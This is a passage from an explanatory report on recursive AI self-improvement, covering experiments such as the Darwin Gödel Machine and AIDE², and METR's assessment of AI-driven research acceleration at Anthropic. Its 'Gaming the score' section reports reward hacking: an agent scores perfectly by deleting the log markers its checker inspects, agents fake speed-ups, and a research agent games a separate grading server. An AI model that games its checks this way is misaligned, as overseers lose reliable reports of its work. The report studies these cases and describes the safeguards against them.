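Most of the gain carried over to tasks and models not used in the search. The drop from 38 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot suggests that some of it did not, and on SWE-bench the agent evolved on Polyglot was only slightly better than the starting agent. A human engineer might have made most of the changes. For instance, the agent learned to edit single lines rather than whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

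Two ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system and ran it again, give better evidence about the loop. In one, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, did all the rewriting. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder because there was no older version to go back to. Some ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

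The agents got better at improving agents, at least for a while. This may partly be because rewriting an agent is a programming job, and the agents were selected for programming. There would be no particular reason to expect the same improvement in agents selected for writing poetry.

### AIDE² and its human-tuned rival

Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, announced a system called AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the company's full account in September. It describes a run in which one agent rewrote another for eight days without human help.

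The inner agent does research tasks, such as training a small model, devising an algorithm or improving another agent's harness. It has a fixed dollar budget for each task and can see a public score as it works. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one. The grades come from private data that the inner agent never sees, and the system accepts a rewrite only if its grade beats the previous best. The outer agent was Weco's own commercial agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing. The inner agent began as a much simpler program of the same type.

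The system accepted seven of the 99 rewrites, and the inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-tuned commercial agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final inner agent also matched or beat the commercial agent on four outside benchmarks, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The weather result is the most impressive because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. However, an earlier version from the same run did better than the final one on both weather forecasting and the machine-learning competitions.

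The first two accepted rewrites came early, and the other five followed about every 16 steps, with no sign of speeding up. There was little reason to expect faster progress, because the outer agent stayed the same throughout. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The final agent switches between five strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also works from short summaries rather than the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. The rewrites also added some parts that did nothing useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but it didn't change the agent's choice in any held-out run. Srikanth and colleagues say that the evolved agents are hard to interpret and that they don't know which components matter.

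### Whether the improver gets better

AIDE² produced a better research agent, but its main run could not show whether that agent was also better at producing the next one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, uses "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. An agent can improve for many generations while its improver stays the same, but in recursive optimisation the improver has to improve as well.

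Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. The rest study open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the process it uses to improve itself. The survey is limited because three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, one person classified them, and AI companies do not publish all their work.

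This division has no clear place for systems that rewrite their improver while people keep control of the test. Several of the most informative experiments of 2026 used such systems. Liu and colleagues argue that to compare two improvers fairly, researchers should give them the same starting system and budget, use tasks that played no part in their development, and report separately the resources used to make the new improver. Comparisons from three projects come fairly close to this standard.

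Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents edit their improver, the procedure for proposing changes, part of which had been fixed. They evolved agents on two jobs, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved improvers to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds with the improver held fixed, the original improver typically left the score unchanged, while the evolved ones raised it by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving only the improver gave nearly all of this gain, while moving only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10.

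The evolved improvers had acquired general methods, such as recording which changes helped and keeping notes. One agent noted that its last change had gone too far and that it was now accepting 94 per cent of papers.

The size of the gain is a little misleading, though. The starting agent scored zero because it did not put its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from fixing that. The difference also narrowed in a longer test, in which both kinds of improver could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Runs that began with evolved improvers reached 0.64 and those that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. On programming tasks, where the Darwin Gödel Machine was already strong, making the whole improver editable brought no advantage.

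In what it called the ignition test, Weco put an evolved inner agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-tuned agent. Each had three runs, starting from the same inner agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-tuned agent, but finished slightly lower. Three runs were too few to tell them apart, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

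*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for a revised improver. Its system can change the training data, the harness and the model, and a higher-level program revises how the system chooses among these changes. After one round of improvement, the researchers made two copies of the result. The original improver raised one copy's average benchmark score by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2. Over five rounds, the system gained 26.2 points with continued revision of its improver and 20.7 without it.

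| Comparison | Original or human-tuned improver | Evolved or revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, gain in 50 rounds with the improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.63 |
| Hyperagents, final score after 200 rounds of self-rewriting | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| AIDE², average final grade after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| MetaRSI, gain in the second round | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| MetaRSI, total gain over five rounds | 20.7 points | 26.2 points |

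Even in MetaRSI, the gains shrank between the second round and the fifth, from 4.9 points to 0.7 with the original improver and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the revised one. The revised improver gained more at each step but did not stop the decline. Liu and colleagues also point out that these figures exclude the resources used to revise the improver, so its real advantage is smaller.

Benchmark scores cannot go above 100 per cent, which might explain some of the slowdown. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, six leading AI models improved their own harnesses over three rounds, and their average score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 80.0 to 87.3, then 90.1, then 91.3. The first round removed 36 per cent of the remaining failures, the second 22 per cent and the third 12 per cent. If failures were falling exponentially, each round would remove the same share, so the ceiling does not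 fully explain the decline. However, the remaining failures may have been the hardest, and three rounds are a short record.

Part of the difficulty is that these systems mostly select agents by each agent's own score, and a high-scoring agent may not produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also builds on Schmidhuber's idea, is designed to correct this. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Liu and colleagues report that an agent's current score and its descendants' success can diverge, though estimates of an agent's potential depend on how the search distributes its effort.

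### Gaming the score

Many modern systems have behaved like Eurisko's credit-taking rule, raising their scores without doing the job better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. Their checking program looked for special markers in the agents' logs, and one evolved agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

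In a self-improving system, a rewrite that games the score does more damage than a single wrong result, because it can enter the archive and become the parent of later versions. If it also makes its descendants better at gaming the score, the loop will strengthen the wrong ability.

AIDE² showed the opposite trend. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing faster code for graphics processors, a type of task not used in selection. The agents could see how fast their code ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into real training programs and counted a case as reward hacking when the apparent gain did not carry over properly. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the human-tuned agent. *Welcome to July 15, 2026*, a newsletter on Weco's July announcement (theinnermostloop, 2026), gave earlier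 figures of 63 and 34 per cent.

The final agent hacked about 12 of the 38 test cases, and the human-tuned agent about 15. With so few cases, that difference is too small to show that one is more honest than the other. The fall from about 21 cases to 12 is more convincing. Private grading probably helped, since an agent gained nothing by raising only its public score. But one of the rewrites also added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that general solutions were better. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes reduced the hacking, and the reminder may account for some of the reduction.

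The design of the starting code can also affect whether agents' results are valid. In a Weco talk published by AI Engineer (2026), agents built fraud detectors from a program that handled training and validation data in the same function. Over 18 runs, the best solutions contained 13 cases in which test data had leaked into training. After the engineers separated the two steps, they found no leaks in another 18 runs.

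Anthropic built an automated research agent, removed the answers from its workspace and scored its submissions on a separate server, but the agent still found ways to game the score. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### What stays fixed

Like Lenat's program with its protected code, all these systems had parts they could not change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE², people chose the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and the language models stayed frozen. The main experiments also used fixed rules for choosing which agents to build on. These restrictions make the results easier to interpret and the systems easier to control, but they limit how far the systems can improve.

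A better harness gets more out of a model, but only up to a point. Tan and colleagues call a system that learns only from its own output a "closed amplifier" because it can arrange and strengthen abilities the model already has, but anything new must come from outside sources such as experiments, documents or people. Their own system also retrained its model on data the system had generated, and its gains still shrank.

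Retraining has its own risks. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained on its own attempts at programming improved at first, but its score sometimes fell almost to zero later in the same run. The tests were sound, so cheating did not cause the drop.

The scoring test limits which improvements a system can find. An agent that already passes almost every task gets little information about what to try next, and an improvement in something the test does not measure does not raise the score. This favours subjects where a computer can easily check the answer. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69 per cent relied on such checks. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best with strong checks, such as formal proofs, and worst when the only check is the model's own judgement.

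The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators together with its agents, so the test changes along with the programs being tested. It still uses known correct answers to decide when a new evaluator may replace an old one. Those answers have to stay fixed outside the loop, because otherwise the system could raise its scores by making the test easier.

Testing also limits how quickly these programs can improve. AIDE² took about two hours per rewrite, and a Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Srikanth and colleagues note that testing a new agent takes much more resources than proposing one, because the agent has to carry out whole research projects, several times each to average out luck. An outer agent that thought of rewrites instantly would therefore save little time unless its rewrites were also more likely to work. Harder research tasks would take even longer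 to run. Weco could not settle its ignition test for the same reason, since every extra data point would have required another complete run of self-improvement.

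## AI companies using AI to build the next AI

The self-improving programs described above mostly rewrote the code around a language model without changing the model itself. AI companies use their current models to help build new ones. If a better model speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner or is more capable, and can speed up the next round even more. The companies do most of this work in private, so the evidence comes from figures they publish about themselves, one long outside inspection, and tests that imitate parts of the research.

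### What AI does at each step

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes roughly five steps:

1. Researchers think of possible improvements, such as a different mix of training data or a new training method.
2. Engineers write the code to try them out, and maintain the much larger body of software that runs the training.
3. The company tests the ideas on small models, because a full-sized training run costs too much to spend on a guess.
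4. It trains the full-sized model, which first learns to predict text and then practises tasks and learns from its successes. Engineers watch for crashes and other faults throughout.
5. It evaluates the new model's abilities and safety. Any weaknesses suggest ideas for the next model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes in detail how far the company's Claude models have spread through these steps. Claude writes most of the code, and Anthropic considers it at least as good as a skilled person at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It also helps to keep training running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting, work that would normally have taken two or three days. People still do most of the first step and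 decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

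In August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

This is a large change in autonomy for six months, though the index probably exaggerates how sudden it was. A task counts as AI-led only once it crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement in the model can move many tasks past it at about the same time. Claude also rated its own share of the work, which could bias the index.

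### Anthropic's figures on code and output

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure cautious because its method misses some of Claude's code and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. But a high share is weak evidence of faster development, since instructing Claude and checking its work could take engineers as long as writing the code themselves.

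Output per engineer is more relevant. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's article also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so 2024 is the clearer comparison. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

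In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered how such estimates can go wrong.

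The largest number comes from a test Anthropic gives to every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

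Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not apply to real training. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, so it has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix code, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. The test is better for comparing models, because they all start from the same code.

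### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He started with a standard formula from economics:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code they produce, N is the amount of other work they do, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa estimated β at one half, with considerable uncertainty. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

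The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one kind of work replaces the other, to 1. That assumption could easily be wrong, since a researcher gains little from ten finished programs without time to think about the results. Kwa therefore tried other values of the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
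|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (replaces it poorly) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (replaces it well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer barely changes, because how much code the researchers produce also depends on how they spend their time. If extra code were of little use, they would spend less time coding, and could produce eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code were very useful, they would spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, since the amount of code could then at most double.

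The calculation is less reliable in how it values a line of code. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task as those without it. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, research output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with when programming took more effort. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

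Experiments need chips, so even a reliable figure for researchers' output would not be enough to calculate the speed of research. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, 2.8 times the output makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would require 3.5 times the output.

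### Why self-reports mislead

METR has particular reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. They picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, most an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

Experienced open-source developers expected AI to save them time, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, according to a METR result that Willison quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They still believed it had sped them up by about 20 per cent. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with the tools.

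AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers in late 2026. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured still matters, because a similar gap could affect any survey of this kind.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimated its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

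METR (2026) proposed replacing the old design with shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with questionnaires and data on how developers use AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own speed-up at about twofold on average, according to Kwa. So METR has revised its view of the tools upwards, but partly on the basis of self-reports, which its first trial gave reason to doubt.

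Anthropic relies on such evidence too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic had issued in February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers.

By October staff were giving much higher estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that were true, research would be nearly four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even without more computing power. METR, which had access to the company's internal data that month, put the actual acceleration at about half that.

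### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, is the closest look that outsiders have published at this loop inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

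METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark cannot track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. The ECI uses the benchmarks that models share to jointly estimate every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability.

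METR plotted each model's score against the date the model became available, then compared the slopes of two fitted trends, one up to October 2025 and one after. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and gives the later slope as about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before the break.

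| Analysis | Later rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence as well | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95 per cent interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on what METR assumes about how difficulty is spread among the tasks.

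Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of a benchmark and its successor solves 80 per cent. The gain in ability is small if most of the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the old ones, and large if they are much harder. The Elo ratings of chess programs have the same problem of scale. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

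The estimate of 1.4 is harder to dismiss, because it more than halves the acceleration. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

### A jump, a late start or a faster loop

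The graph could also show a single jump rather than lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a step up at Mythos with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models rule out this simplest version. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. In that case the models are still improving faster than before, though by less than METR's main estimate.

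*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may have sped up because it got the benefits of reasoning training a year after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Companies use this training to teach models, by trial and error, to work through a problem before answering. The best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, and OpenAI accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The blogger asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a different cause from OpenAI's. Few people thought that AI agents had caused OpenAI's, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

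This is a serious objection, and the available evidence does not settle it. Ruling out a one-off jump does not answer it, because the change at OpenAI also lasted. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a better training method can speed up progress with the same compute. METR partly agrees about the timing. It thinks that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, and that AI's share had grown by October 2026.

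METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. The 80 per cent is a subjective judgement that METR called substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

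Anthropic's acceleration may not be self-sustaining, because the company was also hiring and its training compute kept growing, even if that growth did not speed up. METR's figures therefore do not show how fast Anthropic would progress if it added AI labour but kept the same staff and chips. Whether the loop could keep accelerating by itself depends on the growth models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

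Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. Such measurements are also getting more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's own tests of public models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of tasks that its best models fail.

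### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Among the removed material, Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", by METR's own account.

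Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a precise account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. The details would also help outsiders choose between METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's.

In April 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration from AI "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August it wrote in its public risk report that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic acknowledged the true figure might be higher but thought it more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

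Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

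METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether AI can do the research itself

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Several tests in 2026 were meant to measure how much of the research AI can do.

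Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher chose a poor next step. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and asked to suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Because the company had picked moments when people chose badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

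In another experiment, agents had to find a way for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' total was about ten times the researchers' working hours, assuming the researchers worked normal weeks. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

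*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents the research questions from unpublished conference submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

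A difference between the tasks helps reconcile these results. In Anthropic's experiment on supervision, the agents had a score to improve, so they could run many experiments and keep what worked. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

Anthropic argues that this weakness need not hold AI progress back much. It says that important new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up development a great deal without having important new ideas itself, as long as people supply enough of them. But the rate at which people supply ideas would then limit the rest of the work. Anthropic has already seen a similar limit, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

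### Gradable tasks and commercial interests

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that faster progress on benchmarks is evidence of recursive self-improvement. He points out that companies now train models by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check, and that most benchmarks contain the same kind of task. He accepts that this training makes models better at such tasks, including programming, but does not think this shows that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement.

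Salvaggio also questions the "self" in self-improvement. Many agents running on the same model tend to settle on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He argues that someone or something has to supply variety and a signal of what counts as better, and he cites the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found as support.

His first point is a good reason to discount the benchmark evidence, and METR has a similar reservation. The point does less to weaken the claim that AI speeds up research, because programming is easy to check and makes up a large part of the work. His second point applies best to a loop with no people in it. Anthropic's researchers still choose the problems and bring in outside ideas, so its progress could speed up even if agents working alone would repeat themselves without making progress.

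Salvaggio is also suspicious of the source of these figures. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that its report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its products are improving twice as fast as before.

He calls the report "commissioned", which is a little misleading. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

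Anthropic has conflicting interests in how large the acceleration appears. A higher estimate supports its share price and the warning of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September for the industry to slow down. But it also brings the company closer to the threshold in its own safety policy, and METR complained that the August risk report made the acceleration look too small.

Outsiders can check for the change in late 2025 without Anthropic's help because, as nostalgebraist notes, it is visible in the ordinary ECI, which uses public models. But they can't check how much of the change AI caused.

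## Software written by AI agents: complexity and human review

Open-source projects publish every change to their code, so outsiders can study how AI agents affect the code without relying on an AI company's data. Complexity is also easier to measure in software than in societies or patents, because a program's code records its parts and most of the dependencies among them.

Software was growing more complex long before AI wrote any of it. In the 1970s Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady, computer scientists at IBM, studied successive releases of its OS/360 operating system and proposed what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution. The law of continuing change holds that a program in use must keep changing as the world around it changes, or it becomes less and less useful. The law of increasing complexity holds that these changes make the program more complex unless someone does extra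 work to prevent it.

In a payroll program, for example, a programmer adds an exception when the tax rules change, and a year later someone adds an exception to that exception. Restructuring the program would be cleaner, but it takes time and brings users no visible benefit.

The second law is hard to refute, because its "unless" clause can account for any program that stayed simple. But there is good evidence for the general tendency. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) cites earlier research in which structural faults persisted, compounded and resisted removal, a pattern that another team confirmed in 485 releases of 14 open-source systems. It is still unclear whether AI agents mostly add to the complexity or mostly do the extra work that keeps it down.

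### How to measure a program's complexity

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through the code, and for simple programs it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. This program sets the price of a museum ticket:

```
price = 10
if age < 12:  price = 5
if member:    price = price - 2
```

Code that checks whether a visitor is a child and then whether the visitor is a member contains two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. There are four routes through it, one for each combination of answers, but the fourth only recombines steps from the other three. Ten such decisions in a row would give a cyclomatic complexity of 11 and 1,024 possible routes.

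SonarQube, a program that inspects code for faults, uses a newer measure called cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. The measure adds a penalty when one decision is inside another. The two decisions above score 1 each. If only children could get the member discount, and the membership test were inside the age test, the membership test would score 2. Cognitive complexity would rise from 2 to 3, while cyclomatic complexity would stay the same.

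Researchers count architectural smells to assess how the larger parts of a program depend on one another, which neither measure captures. One such smell is two packages that depend on each other, so nobody can safely change one without checking both.

Total complexity also rises whenever a program grows, even if the new code is simple. In 2010, for instance, Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson found that the average complexity of a function in the Linux kernel had fallen over 14 years, mainly because developers had added many small functions as the program grew.

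### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once, run commands and test its own work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, identifying them by their Cursor configuration files. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

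The comparison group was 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor, used the same programming languages and had been similarly active beforehand. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If complexity rose by 50 per cent in the adopting projects and 10 per cent in the others, for example, the method would attribute roughly 40 percentage points of the increase to Cursor. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor, as they did in the months before adoption.

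In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Cognitive complexity was on average 42 per cent higher after adoption and SonarQube warnings were 30 per cent higher, and both stayed high.

He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affected the next month's output. The elasticity was about −0.72, so doubling a project's complexity would cut the number of lines added by about 39 per cent. (The paper's figure of 64.5 per cent comes from converting the coefficient with the wrong sign.) The 42 per cent rise they observed would cut output by about 22 per cent. This effect is much too small to explain the slowdown, since Cursor nearly tripled the lines added in the same model. Complexity would have had to rise more than fourfold to cancel that gain.

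Developers may have stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off and it struggled with harder problems. Output stayed higher in months when they were still editing its configuration files.

Much of the added complexity came from the amount of new code. After adjusting for each project's growth, He and colleagues found that Cursor was associated with about 9 per cent more complexity. So the code was somewhat more convoluted than human code, but a team that wrote as much by hand would also have had a lot more to maintain.

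### Later studies

Two studies from 2026 used similar methods on newer tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) looked at projects that began accepting changes from autonomous coding agents. Complexity and warnings rose again, but only projects with no sign of earlier AI use had large gains in speed, and most of those gains came early.

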